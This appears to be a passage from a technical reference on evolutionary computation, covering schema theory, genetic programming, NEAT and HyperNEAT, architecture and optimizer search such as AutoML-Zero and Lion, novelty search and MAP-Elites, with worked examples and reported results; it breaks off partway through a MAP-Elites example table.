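Holland was more optimistic about how evolution copes with many parts. He thought that genetic algorithms find good combinations of a few parts, called *building blocks*, spread them through the population and then use crossover to assemble them into larger combinations.

To make this precise, Holland defined a *schema* as a pattern in which some positions are fixed and an asterisk allows either value. For example, 11\*\*\*\*\*\* covers all eight-bit strings that begin with two ones. Let $m(H,t)$ be the number of strings in generation $t$ that match schema $H$, $f(H)$ their average fitness and $\bar f$ the average fitness of the population. If parents are chosen in proportion to fitness, Holland's *schema theorem* gives a lower bound on the expected number of matches in the next generation:

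$$\mathbb{E}[m(H,t+1)] \ge m(H,t)\,\frac{f(H)}{\bar f}\left(1-p_c\,\frac{\delta(H)}{\ell-1}\right)(1-p_m)^{o(H)}$$

The first fraction gives the effect of selection. The bracket accounts for crossover, which happens with probability $p_c$ and can split a schema. Here $\delta(H)$ is the distance between the schema's outermost fixed positions, and $\ell$ is the number of positions in the string. The last factor is the probability that mutation, at a rate of $p_m$ per bit, leaves all $o(H)$ fixed positions unchanged.

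Short schemas survive crossover much better than long ones. In Roli's population of four eight-bit strings, from the first section of this reference, only 11001011 matches 11\*\*\*\*\*\*. It has fitness 5 and the population average is 3.25, so selection alone would give it about 1.54 copies on average. One of the seven possible crossover cuts falls between the schema's two ones, and both escape mutation with probability $(7/8)^2$. The bound is $1.54 \times 6/7 \times 0.77$, or about 1.01, so this schema should stay at roughly one copy. The same string also matches 1\*\*\*\*\*\*1, but every possible cut separates the two ends, so the bound for that schema is zero.

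The theorem is correct, but it covers only one generation, and a schema's advantage changes as the population changes. The theorem also doesn't show that two good schemas will be good together. That claim is the *building-block hypothesis*, and whether it holds for a given problem depends on the epistasis between the blocks.

Melanie Mitchell, Stephanie Forrest and Holland designed the "Royal Road" problem, a test that should have been ideal for the genetic algorithm. It uses strings of 64 bits in eight blocks of eight. Each block scores 8 points if it is all ones and nothing otherwise, so the blocks are short, valuable and independent. *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?* reports that the genetic algorithm needed an average of 61,334 evaluations, while a simple hill climber, which flips one random bit and keeps the result unless it is worse, needed 6,179.

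The hill climber did well because it accepts changes that don't affect the score. It can therefore keep trying different settings of an unfinished block until all eight positions are ones, which takes about 301 trials for the first block. Later blocks take longer because more of the flips land in finished blocks and are wasted. The calculated total of 6,549 trials agrees well with the experiment. Two other hill climbers, which moved only when the score improved, never found the answer within 256,000 evaluations.

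The genetic algorithm suffered from *hitchhiking*. When one string completed a block, its descendants quickly took over the population, and they also inherited the string's zeros elsewhere. Crossover could then do little to remove those zeros, because the parents had them in the same places.

Mitchell and colleagues also calculated how fast crossover could be in an idealized algorithm that generates random strings and immediately saves any new block it finds. It would take about 700 evaluations to solve this problem, roughly a ninth as many as the hill climber, but only because someone has specified in advance which blocks to save. With a 128-bit version of the problem, a larger population and gentler rewards, the real genetic algorithm overtook the hill climber on the intermediate levels, but neither completed the problem within a million evaluations. In *Fitness Landscapes*, Mitchell and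 Forrest conclude that the building-block hypothesis is not enough to explain when a genetic algorithm will perform better.

Mathematicians later proved that crossover can help a great deal. The gap problem from the previous section shows how. If two parents each have 95 ones out of 100 bits, with their zeros in different places, they disagree on ten bits. A child that takes each bit from either parent at random gets all ten ones with probability $1/2^{10}$. When mutation is also applied, the child is perfect about once in 2,800 tries, compared with once in 26 billion for mutation alone.

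This works only if the parents have different zeros, and selection tends to make them alike. Around 2000, Thomas Jansen and Ingo Wegener became the first to prove a large advantage for crossover on this problem. They had to assume that crossover was very rare to show that the population stayed varied. At ordinary crossover rates, the proven gain is closer to the single factor of $n$ mentioned earlier. Jansen and Wegener also constructed problems that take polynomial time with crossover but exponential time with mutation alone. On the easy problem of counting ones, Dirk Sudholt proved that crossover makes the search about twice as fast.

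So a piece of one solution must still work inside another, and the population must also keep a range of partial solutions. The genetic algorithm failed to keep that range on the Royal Road. With ordinary computer programs, it is doubtful that a piece of one would work inside another, because code usually relies on the code around it.

### What happened when programs grew

Genetic programming, which evolves tree-shaped programs, is the most direct test of whether evolution can assemble many interacting parts. By 2010 John Koza had counted 76 results from it that he judged competitive with human work, including electronic circuits that matched patented inventions. He also reported that successive tenfold increases in computing power had brought qualitatively harder results, progressing from toy problems to recently patented inventions and a few new ones.

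That is some evidence that the method scales, but circuits suit it well. A simulator can measure how close a circuit comes to the desired behaviour, so designs that partly work can get partial credit, and the finished designs have few parts compared with a large program.

Langdon (2022), in *Failed Disruption Propagation in Integer Genetic Programming*, evolved programs to produce the first twenty Fibonacci numbers, in which each number is the sum of the previous two. The programs could add, subtract, multiply and look up their own earlier answers. One evolved solution had only 29 nodes, where a node is a single operation or input. About $2 \times 10^{25}$ programs of exactly that size are possible, though many of them are equivalent. With a population of 50,000 programs, 47% of runs found a solution within 50 generations, or about five million program evaluations per success. Evolution was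 far better than guessing, but it still needed a lot of evaluations to find a simple formula.

Langdon then let ten runs continue for 1,000 generations. The programs grew enormously, although the problem stayed the same. Five of the ten programs taken from the end of the runs were correct, and they had between 771 and 53,305 nodes. The largest, with 131,159 nodes, was wrong. This growth of useless code, known as *bloat*, has troubled genetic programming from the start. It happens partly because crossover is less likely to damage a program if most of its code does nothing.

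To find out how much of the code mattered, Langdon replaced the value of every node in all ten programs with a random number, one node and one of the twenty test cases at a time, and checked the final output. Of the 9.7 million errors introduced this way, 99.7% had no effect on the output. Adding 1 to the value instead gave nearly the same result.

Errors deep in a program often don't affect its output, because computing loses information. If a program adds 3 and 5, the result is 8, the same as for 2 and 6, so later steps that use the result run the same way in either case. In these programs, errors often disappeared because they were multiplied by zero or changed the index of a lookup that would have failed anyway. Each further level of nesting is another place where an error can disappear. On average, 14 to 23 levels reduced the number of surviving errors a hundredfold, and nearly all the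 errors that changed the output occurred close to it.

The effect of a small change to a program depends on how deep in the program it occurs. Changes near the output do have effects, many of them harmful, but changes deep inside mostly have none, so the fitness landscape there is flat and selection cannot favour one variant over another. Langdon describes software in general as robust, not fragile. Some neutral changes can help, because a population can drift through equivalent designs until it reaches one that a small change can improve. Srivastava and colleagues note that in biological models, large connected sets of equivalent genotypes make good designs easier to reach. But when hardly any change has an effect, most trials provide no information about which designs are better.

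Far longer runs have had the same problem. Langdon (2017), in *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations*, followed populations for up to 100,000 generations and saw no sign of building blocks, though bloat did seem to have a limit. Langdon and Banzhaf (2019), in *Faster Genetic Programming GPquick via multicore and Advanced Vector Extensions*, extended runs to a million generations on a single server that performed up to 139 billion program operations per second. The task was to match a polynomial of degree six, and crossover produced programs of almost 400 million instructions. These runs show that more computation and larger programs are not enough to produce more capable ones, but they do not show what evolution could do with a richer problem, because a fixed target this simple puts little pressure on programs to develop anything new.

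In 2024 Langdon compared these runs with Richard Lenski's laboratory bacteria, which could still evolve after 75,000 generations. The programs improved more and more slowly as they grew, because huge trees become robust to crossover. Tests found that ordinary C and C++ software can also absorb many changes to its source code. Langdon's Fibonacci experiments suggest that, to catch most errors, a test would need to check the computation within about five to seven levels of where the error occurs, whereas an ordinary fitness score checks only the final output.

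## Encodings and the evolution of architectures and learning rules

Langdon's evolved programs became hard to improve partly because genetic programming stores them as deeply nested trees, in which most small changes have no effect. Changing how candidates are stored changes which solutions the search can produce and which are a single mutation apart. For neural networks, the main choice is whether to store every connection separately or to store a rule that generates the connections.

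### One gene per connection

A *direct encoding* gives each connection its own gene. The best-known example is NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), which Stanley and Miikkulainen presented in *Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies* in 2002. A NEAT gene records which two units the connection joins, its weight, whether it is switched on, and a serial number. Mutations can change weights, add a connection between two units that had none, or split an existing connection by putting a new unit in the middle. After a split, the connection into the new unit gets a weight of 1 and the one out of it gets the old weight, so the network behaves almost as before and the mutation is a fairly small step on the landscape.

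The serial numbers make crossover possible. Suppose a network has three hidden units (units between the inputs and the outputs), A, B and C. The genes can list them in any of 3! = 6 orders, and all six networks behave identically. But crossing A, B, C with C, B, A can produce C, B, C, which has lost A. With ten hidden units there are 3.6 million equivalent orders. NEAT gives each new gene the next number in a global count, and children inherit the numbers unchanged. When two networks mate, the program lines up the genes whose numbers match, since these descend from the same original mutation.

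New structure also needs protection, because an added unit usually lowers fitness until evolution has had time to adjust its weights. NEAT groups similar networks into species, divides each network's fitness by the size of its species, and allocates offspring to each species in proportion to its total adjusted fitness. For example, if one species has 100 members that each score 10 and a new species has two members that each score 6, their adjusted totals are 10 and 6. The two new networks therefore produce 37.5% of the next generation, although they score lower than all the others.

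NEAT starts with networks that have no hidden units, which keeps the number of weights small early in the search. Stanley and Miikkulainen tested it on XOR, a task in which the network must output 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. This requires at least one hidden unit. NEAT succeeded in all 100 runs after evaluating 4,755 networks on average, and the solutions had about 7.5 active connections. NEAT also evolved networks that could balance two poles on a moving cart, 25 times faster than a method that evolved growth rules for networks and five times faster than one that kept the network layout fixed.

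Nearly five thousand trials is a lot for seven or eight connections, and larger networks are harder because evolution has to find each weight separately. Gauci and Stanley (2010), in *Autonomous Evolution of Topographic Regularities in Artificial Neural Networks*, illustrate the problem with checkers. A piece can threaten its neighbour in the same way anywhere on the board, but a directly encoded network has to learn this again for every square.

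### A small network that generates a large one

An *indirect encoding* stores a description from which the program builds the network. In HyperNEAT, which Stanley, D'Ambrosio and Gauci (2009) introduced in *A Hypercube-Based Encoding for Evolving Large-Scale Neural Networks*, the description is a small neural network. The designer gives each unit of the large network a position, for instance on a grid that matches the checkers board. For every pair of units, the program feeds both positions, $(x_1, y_1)$ and $(x_2, y_2)$, into the small network and uses its output as the weight of the connection between them. It then tests the large network on the task and assigns the score to the small one, and NEAT evolves only the small networks.

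The small network is a *compositional pattern-producing network*, or CPPN. Its units compute functions that suit regular patterns, such as a bell curve, which is symmetric, or a sine wave, which repeats. A very simple CPPN might compute

$$w = a\,e^{-b\left[(x_1-x_2)^2+(y_1-y_2)^2\right]},$$

which connects each unit strongly to units in the same place and weakly to distant ones. Two grids of 8 by 8 units have 64 × 64 = 4,096 connections between them. A direct encoding has to find 4,096 numbers, and this formula has two. A mutation that lowers $b$ widens the area that every unit responds to, all at once. With grids of 55 by 55 units there are about 9.2 million connections, and the formula still has two numbers.

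A useful CPPN would need more numbers, perhaps 30. If each number can take 1,000 values, there are $10^{90}$ CPPNs with a given layout, compared with about $10^{27{,}000{,}000}$ ways to set 9.2 million weights directly. So the encoding leaves out almost every large network. This helps only if good networks are far more common among those that remain than among large networks in general, which is plausible when the task has a regular geometry. To handle an exception to the pattern, such as one square with its own rules, a CPPN needs extra structure, whereas a direct encoding needs only a few changed weights.

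Stanley and colleagues evolved networks with more than eight million connections that could tell visual patterns apart. The same CPPN could also generate the connections for a larger grid without further evolution. In the checkers experiments, Gauci and Stanley evolved networks to beat one fixed opponent and then tested them against variants of it. The networks that did best against the variants had smoother patterns of connections. This is only a correlation, but we would expect it if those networks had learned something that holds across the whole board.

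Engineers can also build such regularities in by hand. Gauci and Stanley cite a case in which using a symmetric network for a symmetric robot reduced the number of evaluations by a factor of eight. HyperNEAT can discover the symmetry itself, but a person still has to choose the coordinates. Choosing them is easy for a board game but much less so for general intelligence, since subjects such as law have no natural layout on a grid. Stanley and Miikkulainen had avoided indirect encodings in NEAT because a poorly understood encoding can steer the search towards a bad class of networks.

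### The same picture with different neighbours

Two networks can have the same layout and fitness but very different neighbours. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. Each picture came from a CPPN that took the position of a pixel and returned its colour. Visitors saw 15 pictures at a time and picked the ones they liked, and a version of NEAT used those as parents for the next set. Nobody set an overall goal. Most CPPNs produce shapeless blobs, but the visitors found thousands of interesting images, including a butterfly and a skull.

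Kumar and colleagues rearranged the evolved skull network into regular layers without changing what it computes. They gave a second network the same layout but random weights, and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull, which it did almost perfectly. Each unit has a value at every pixel, so they could draw its output as an image. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears early, and separate units handle features such as the eyes and the mouth. In the trained network, the left and right halves of the image differ in all 12 inner layers and match only in the output.

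The researchers also varied one weight at a time. In the evolved network, one weight changes how far the mouth opens and another makes the skull wink, and the result usually still looks like a skull. In the trained network, such changes only produce meaningless distortions. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organization a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because the network stores one idea, such as the shape of half a face, in several disconnected pieces, and entangled because changing one feature disturbs others that should be independent.

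An evolutionary search starting from the first skull could reach other plausible faces, but one starting from the second would mostly find noise. How easily a search finds its next improvement therefore depends on both the encoding and which of many equivalent solutions it has reached.

Evolution alone does not seem to explain the difference. In an earlier experiment, researchers used NEAT to evolve networks that reproduced fixed Picbreeder images, and these networks were more bloated than the originals. Kumar and colleagues put more weight on the path by which the images evolved. The skull's ancestors were symmetric long before they looked like faces, so later features could build on that symmetry. They also think the visitors' taste helped, because people like regular patterns and kept breeding them. An automated search for general AI would need some substitute for that taste.

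This is weak evidence about larger systems. The study analyses three pictures, and each trained network learned just one image, so it did not have to represent how skulls can vary. Kumar and colleagues suspect that language models are fractured too. They point out that GPT-3, a 2020 model, could add up pencils and pens but failed at the same sum with chickens and ducks. GPT-4 got it right. They reply that a network can behave perfectly and still be fractured inside, as the network trained on the skull is. They are right, but this means that nobody can tell from behaviour alone whether a language model is fractured. They also leave open whether training on many skulls would have produced a less fractured network.

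### Who does the work in architecture search

Architecture search, the first of Clune's three pillars, usually evolves only the layout of a network and leaves the weights to gradient descent. *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (Real, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2018) used a method that many later projects adopted. At each step, the program chooses a parent by tournament, mutates and trains a copy of it, adds the copy to the population and removes the oldest member, however good it is. A network that scored well by luck therefore soon disappears, and its design survives only if its descendants also score well.

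The result, AmoebaNet-A, was the first evolved image classifier to beat hand-designed ones. A scaled-up version reached 83.9% accuracy on ImageNet, a record at the time. Evolution also found good networks faster than a reinforcement-learning search on the same hardware, especially early on. But at equal size, AmoebaNet-A was only about as accurate as networks found by more complicated search methods.

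Such searches required a lot of computation because the program had to train every candidate. In 2018 they could use hundreds of graphics processors, but within about two years comparable experiments needed only one. In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) credit this reduction to better search spaces.

In a well-prepared search space, a sophisticated search method may have little advantage over random search. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, compared ENAS, a leading method, with random search that stopped training poor candidates early. Random search did at least as well on both a language task and an image task. A second version, in which the random candidates shared weights to reduce training, achieved the best result that any architecture search had yet reported on the language task. According to Real, Liang and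 colleagues, several other comparisons also found that sophisticated methods were often only marginally better than random search in the same space.

Random search can succeed when good candidates are common. If one candidate in a hundred is good, 300 random picks will include at least one good one with probability $1 - 0.99^{300}$, or about 95%. Designers had made good candidates common by building the space from layers that experts already knew to work. Elsken, Metzen and Hutter (2018), in *Neural Architecture Search*, note that prior knowledge about suitable architectures can shrink the space and simplify the search, but also introduces a human bias that may keep the search from finding novel architectures.

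Much of the credit for these architectures therefore belongs to the people who designed the search spaces. The search improved accuracy somewhat and saved them from trying the combinations by hand. But these successes provide little evidence about whether evolution could find good architectures in a space that nobody had prepared.

A planning program can now do some of the preparation. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026), an automated planner divides the architecture into 10 to 20 slots and proposes four to eight alternatives for each. This allows between a million ($4^{10}$) and a billion billion ($8^{20}$) combinations, and the search may score at most 160 of them. Its evolutionary stage starts from one seed design, ten close variants and five random designs. With so few trials, the quality of the result probably depends mostly on the planner's slots and the seed.

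### AutoML-Zero

The AutoML-Zero project took the opposite approach, giving evolution as little as possible. Real and colleagues allowed 65 operations, roughly those people learn by the end of high school, such as adding, taking a sine or multiplying a matrix by a vector. They left out derivatives and everything specific to machine learning.

Each candidate is a program with three parts. *Setup* runs once at the start. *Predict* receives an example and produces an answer. *Learn* then receives the correct answer and can change the program's memory. After training, the experimenters switch Learn off and measure how well Predict does on new examples. All three parts start out empty. A mutation inserts or removes an instruction, changes one of an instruction's inputs or constants, or replaces a whole part with random instructions.

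To find out how rare good programs are, Real and colleagues first tested random programs on tasks in which the answer is a weighted sum of the inputs. They made the search easier by allowing only the operations that a known solution needs and by fixing the length of each part of the program. Still, only one random program in $10^7$ did better than ordinary linear regression trained by gradient descent. For another task almost as simple, the figure was about one in $10^{12}$. A processor core that tests 10,000 programs a second would take about three years to find one. In the full space, with all 65 operations and any length, good programs must be rarer still.

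Evolution was five times as efficient as random search on the first of these tasks, and its advantage grew as good programs became rarer. Unlike random search, evolution could build on partial solutions. When the examples came from a small non-linear network, random search found no good programs.

Evolution did solve that problem, but the solution depended on how varied the tasks were. When all the examples came from a single network, evolution copied that network's weights into the program. With 100 different networks, no fixed set of weights would work, and evolution produced a program that learns the weights by backpropagation. The available operations did not include derivatives, so the program computes them from multiplications and a step function. A learning method evolved only when the tasks required one, which supports Clune's view that environments matter as much as the search.

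Real and colleagues then allowed the full list of operations. Each task was to tell apart two categories of object from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs. A typical run took five days on 10,000 processor cores, equivalent to about 137 years on one core. At the speeds they quote, a run would have evaluated roughly 10 to 40 trillion programs. In 13 of 20 experiments, the winning program outperformed a hand-designed two-layer network on unseen pairs of categories. They also tested the best program on full-sized images and other collections.

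| Images | Linear model | Two-layer network | Best evolved program |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 77.7% | 82.2% | 84.1% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 59.6% | 85.1% | 88.1% |
| Reduced ImageNet photographs | 76.4% | 78.4% | 80.8% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 97.9% | 98.2% | 98.6% |

The best program adds noise to its inputs, multiplies inputs together in pairs, scales each gradient to a fixed length, and makes its final predictions with the sum of all the weights it has had during training. Researchers already knew all these techniques or close variants of them.

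Evolution also adapted a working network to limited data and limited training time. With only 80 training examples, 8 of 30 runs began adding noise inside the network, a common way to stop it from memorizing the data. No runs did this with 800 examples. When training time was short, all 30 runs evolved a step size that shrinks during training, compared with 3 of 30 when there was plenty of time.

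The search stopped well short of modern methods, since two-layer networks trained by backpropagation were familiar by the 1980s. The programs have no loops or functions, so evolution has to discover each layer of a deeper network separately. They also cannot express convolution, which applies the same small detector across an image. Crossover did not help in preliminary tests.

People also had to repair some of the winning programs. For example, a program might use the squared length of a vector as its step size because that happened to be a good value on the practice tasks. The value would be wrong on new tasks, so the researchers replaced such expressions by hand with constants they could tune. The search also did not start entirely from scratch, since people had separated predicting from learning and decided when each part runs.

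### Lion and the choice of a starting point

An *optimizer* is the rule that turns gradients into changes to a network's weights. In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) searched for new optimizers and left the rest of the training process unchanged. Their programs receive the gradient as an input, whereas in AutoML-Zero evolution had to discover how to compute it.

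The space was still enormous. The programs could use 45 mathematical functions and had no limit on length. AdamW, the usual optimizer for large networks, takes nine statements and nine variables in this language. If every statement has two inputs, there are $45^9 \times 9^{18}$, or about $10^{32}$, programs of that size, not counting the choice of constants. Chen and colleagues tried two million random programs, and the best was clearly worse than AdamW.

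They therefore filled the first population with copies of AdamW. Before testing a new program, the system checked whether it was valid and whether an equivalent one had already been tested. Towards the end of a run, about 89% of new programs were equivalent to earlier ones, and about 70% of the statements had no effect on the result. Some of those statements were still useful, because a later mutation could connect them and so make a larger change than a single mutation normally can. Each run produced 200,000 to 300,000 programs but had to test only 20,000 to 30,000. The search took about 3,000 days of computing time on Google's TPU chips.

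A test lasted up to 20 minutes on one chip, while the training jobs the optimizer was meant for could be more than 10,000 times as large. After a while, programs kept improving on the small tests but got worse on larger ones, and in half of 50 runs this happened early. Chen and colleagues therefore tried promising programs on tasks ten times as large as the small tests. If a program passed, they tried it on tasks a hundred times as large as the small tests.

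The winning program was still cluttered. The researchers removed several functions that made no difference, noticed that three statements together did nothing except take the sign of a number, and merged two memory variables into one. They named the result Lion:

$$u = \operatorname{sign}\big(\beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1) g\big), \qquad w \leftarrow w - \eta\,(u + \lambda w), \qquad m \leftarrow \beta_2 m + (1-\beta_2) g$$

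Here $g$ is the gradient, $m$ is a running average of past gradients, $\eta$ is the step size, and $\lambda$ pulls the weights towards zero. The usual settings are $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.99$. Because $u$ is only a sign, a gradient of 0.001 moves a weight as far as a gradient of 10, apart from the pull towards zero. Lion also uses less memory than AdamW because it stores one running value for each weight instead of two.

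Lion raised the accuracy of some image classifiers on ImageNet by up to two percentage points and reduced the computation for one kind of training by up to a factor of five. Google uses it in the system that predicts clicks on search adverts. In the largest language experiments, however, Lion made no difference to how well the models predicted text, although the finished models did slightly better on average in tests. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) recommends especially careful checks across model sizes for any optimizer found by searching on small tasks.

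Lion is a useful new rule, but it is fairly similar to known ones. Earlier optimizers also used only the sign of the gradient. Lion differs in how it mixes the current gradient with the running average and in how it updates that average. *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) describes a narrower search, in which each candidate is a weighted combination of a few standard operations. On image tasks, the evolved rules outperformed Adam, the method AdamW is based on.

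These experiments show a trade-off between how much a space contains and how easy it is to search. AutoML-Zero's programs could describe entire learning methods, but trillions of trials led to techniques that people already had. The search for Lion started from an excellent rule and needed far fewer trials to find something practical, but it was unlikely to find a very different rule. *OPTScientist* (2026) describes the same dilemma for optimizers. A search over unrestricted code produces many invalid or fragile programs, while a search over a few adjustable parts finds only variations on known methods. Its compromise is a programming language for optimizers that checks that the parts of each program fit together. This makes working programs more common, but the search can use only the kinds of operation that the language's designers included.

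### Optimizers "from zero" in 2026

In *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, Yu, Gong and colleagues (2026) removed most restrictions on the code and let language models write the changes. Unlike Lion, their optimizers work without gradients, using only the scores of the solutions they try. Each candidate is a complete Python project in which a neural network learns to adjust an evolutionary algorithm while it runs. One agent edits the project, and another rewrites the instructions for both agents.

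Yu and colleagues evolve an optimizer from a simple system that already works, despite the phrase "from zero" in their title. In that system, a neural network controls two settings of a standard evolutionary algorithm. The researchers score each system from 0 for no progress to 1 for finding the best possible solution. The starting system averaged 0.883 on problems held back for testing, and the best existing method averaged 0.894. After 100 rounds of editing, the agents had a system that averaged 0.967.

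Yu and colleagues report this as a 121.7% improvement over the best existing method, measuring both from the score of the worst method in the comparison, 0.834. The best existing method scored 0.060 above that, and the new system scored 0.133 above it. The new system closed about 70% of the gap between the best existing method and a perfect score, which is still impressive.

Most of what the agents found was a new combination of published ideas. In the fourth round, they replaced the basic evolutionary algorithm with one much like SHADE, a method published in 2013. The largest jump after that came in round 63, when they added local search borrowed from other known optimizers and gave the neural network information about how far the run had progressed. Python can express far more than AutoML-Zero's 65 operations can, so blind mutation would have had almost no chance of making progress in 100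 attempts. The agents made progress because their language model had learned from human work which changes were worth trying.

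## Selecting for novelty and diversity instead of a single goal

Yu and colleagues could select optimizers by a single score because even their starting system worked well. A search for general AI starts much further from its goal, where a score may give no guidance. Clune points out that in the earlier example of selecting bacteria by IQ test, there is no signal until some candidate is about as intelligent as a child.

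An easier test might not help. Suppose the experimenter selects the bacteria that follow a chemical trail to food fastest. The scores now vary, but the winners may well be small, nimble single cells. The first clumsy clumps of cells, from which animals with brains might later descend, would score badly and die out. This problem, in which selecting for higher fitness leads away from the best solutions, is called *deception*.

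Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, compare deception to a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you pull your fingers apart. To get free, you first have to push them further in, but a score based on how far out they are would penalize that step.

### Stepping stones that nobody would have chosen

A *stepping stone* is an intermediate solution that can lead to a better one, whether or not it looks promising. Stanley became interested in stepping stones through Picbreeder, the picture-breeding website described in the previous section. He told Quanta Magazine that he was breeding an alien face when its round eyes happened to move lower and began to look like wheels. After a few more choices, he had a picture of a sports car. He then traced the ancestry of other interesting pictures and found that nearly all came from pictures that looked completely different.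 Someone who wanted a car and always picked the most car-like picture would have had no reason to keep the alien face.

Stanley sees the same pattern in natural evolution. Our flatworm ancestors were not especially intelligent, but they had matching left and right sides, as we do. Nobody selecting for intelligence would have thought to reward this symmetry. In *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley argue more generally that the more ambitious a goal is, the less a score based on it helps the search.

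Such histories are weaker evidence than they seem, because they start from successes and leave out the aimless searches that led nowhere. Language models also count against a strong version of the claim. Gradient descent trained them mainly to improve one score, how accurately they predict text, and they became quite general. But small improvements raise that score from the very beginning, which isn't true of an IQ test for bacteria. Clune accepts that aiming at a particular task can work when the learner is already close to mastering it.

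### Novelty search

If nobody can recognize the right stepping stones in advance, one option is to reward anything new. Lehman and Stanley's *novelty search* does this and ignores the goal entirely. The designer first chooses a *behaviour description*, a list of numbers that records what a candidate did. For a robot in a maze, it could be the position where the robot ended up. The novelty of a candidate $x$ is its average distance from the $k$ most similar behaviours:

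$$\rho(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\operatorname{dist}(x,\mu_i)$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the $i$th nearest behaviour among the current population and an *archive* of earlier candidates. A candidate enters the archive if its novelty exceeds a threshold. Without the archive, the population could keep returning to behaviours it had already explored. The rest of the loop is as usual, with novelty in place of fitness. The program checks whether a candidate has reached the goal only to determine when to stop.

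Suppose earlier robots stopped 2, 3 and 10 metres along a corridor, and $k$ is 2. A new robot that stops at 4 metres is 1 and 2 metres from its nearest neighbours, so its novelty is 1.5. One that stops at 20 metres scores 13.5. The second robot is more likely to be chosen as a parent, even if the exit is at 5 metres and the first robot stopped closer to it.

Selecting for novelty is more efficient than trying every possible network, because countless different networks make a walking robot fall over at once, and if behaviour is described by the robot's final position, they all count as nearly the same behaviour. Once the search has found a few kinds of fall, the robot has to stay upright for a while to do anything new. Lehman and Stanley also used NEAT, which starts with very small networks, so the search tends to find simple behaviours before complicated ones.

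They tested the method on simulated robots in two mazes. Both had dead ends close to the exit, and in the harder maze a robot had to move well away from the exit before reaching it. One version of the search rewarded robots for ending close to the exit, measured in a straight line, another rewarded novelty, and a third chose parents at random. In a separate experiment, two-legged robots had 15 seconds to walk as far as they could, guided only by a contact sensor on each foot.

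| Result | Novelty | Fitness | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier maze, runs that solved it | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Easier maze, average trials needed | 18,274 | 56,334 | – |
| Harder maze, runs that solved it | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Average distance walked | 4.04 m | 2.88 m | – |
| Longest distance walked | 13.7 m | 6.8 m | – |

Each maze run could use up to 250,000 trials. Counting failed runs, the fitness-based search used more than three million trials per solution to the harder maze, compared with about 42,000 for novelty search. The fitness-based search did no better than random selection on that maze.

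Rewarding distance can also mislead the search for walking robots. A robot that starts to swing its legs rhythmically usually topples at first, so the search discards it in favour of one that falls further forward. More than 40% of the fitness-based runs ended with robots that took fewer than four steps, while 80% of the novelty runs found a rhythmic gait. Even so, four metres in 15 seconds is slow. Novelty search doesn't reward perfecting a gait once it has found one, so Lehman and Stanley suggest refining the gait with an ordinary fitness score.

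The walking networks from novelty search were also much smaller, averaging about 88 connections, compared with 273 for networks from a search for higher scores. Clune suspects that the search for higher scores keeps any hack that helps at the time, as hurried programmers do, and that the result is hard to adapt later. But when he and colleagues tested this, networks from novelty search adapted to new tasks no faster.

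### Rewarding simpler functions in Avida

A search can reward stepping stones and still select for fitness. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) tested how much such rewards matter in Avida, a computer world of programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete. Each program is a sequence of instructions drawn from 26 kinds. The ancestor had 50 instructions and could only copy itself.

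Programs compete for processing time, and a program gets more of it by reading numbers and outputting the correct result of a logic function. The hardest function in the experiment was EQU, which compares two strings of 32 bits and gives a 1 wherever they match. The only instruction that performs logic is nand, which gives 0 if both inputs are 1, and 1 otherwise. EQU takes at least five nands, and other instructions must move the right numbers to the right places between them. Computing one of the simplest functions doubled a program's speed, and harder functions increased it more, up to a factor of 32 for EQU.

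When all eight simpler functions also earned rewards, 23 of 50 populations evolved EQU. When only EQU earned a reward, none of 50 did, although those populations tested more genotypes, 21.5 million on average compared with 12.2 million. The shortest EQU program Lenski and colleagues could write has 19 instructions. There are about $8 \times 10^{26}$ sequences of that length, so even tens of millions of tries give almost no chance of finding a particular one.

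Lenski and colleagues then removed the rewards for each simpler function in turn, and for every pair. EQU still evolved in 124 of 360 populations, including at least one under each of the 36 sets of rewards. So the populations needed some simpler functions to build on, but no particular one was essential.

The researchers could also trace each step of the ancestry. In one population, the first program to perform EQU had 60 instructions, and removing any one of 35 of them destroyed the function. The program also used 22 of those 35 for simpler functions. The mutation just before the one that completed EQU had disabled NAND, one of the simplest functions, and cut fitness by more than half. Only two programs ever carried that mutation without EQU. When the researchers reversed it, EQU disappeared. In three of the 23 successful populations, EQU depended on a harmful mutation one step earlier.

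Lenski and colleagues anticipate the complaint that they rigged the experiment by rewarding useful intermediate steps. They reply that evolutionary theory requires such steps. That is a good answer for biology, but an engineer who wants general AI still has to supply the steps. The experimenters knew that all nine functions could be built from nand, and nobody has a comparable list for general intelligence. Encouragingly, though, their list of rewarded steps did not have to be complete.

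### MAP-Elites

Novelty search may abandon a promising type of solution before improving it, whereas a single fitness score lets one type take over. *Quality diversity* methods avoid both problems by collecting many different solutions, each the best found of its kind. Lehman and Stanley developed the first of these methods, in which candidates compete only with others that behave similarly, so a candidate can survive even if other types perform better.

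Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe a simpler method called MAP-Elites. The user chooses a fitness score and a few features, and divides the range of each feature into intervals to make a grid. Each cell holds the best candidate found with those features. Suppose we want fast robots and choose height and weight as the features. After the program has placed a few random robots in the grid, the map of their speeds might look like this:

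| | Light | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 3 | 5 | empty |
| Tall | empty | 2 | 4 |

The program then repeats four steps. It picks an occupied cell at random, mutates a copy of the robot in it, measures the child's speed, height and weight, and finds the child's cell. The child takes the cell if it is empty or if the current occupant is slower. Four trials might go as follows:

| Parent | Child | Result |
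|---|---|---|
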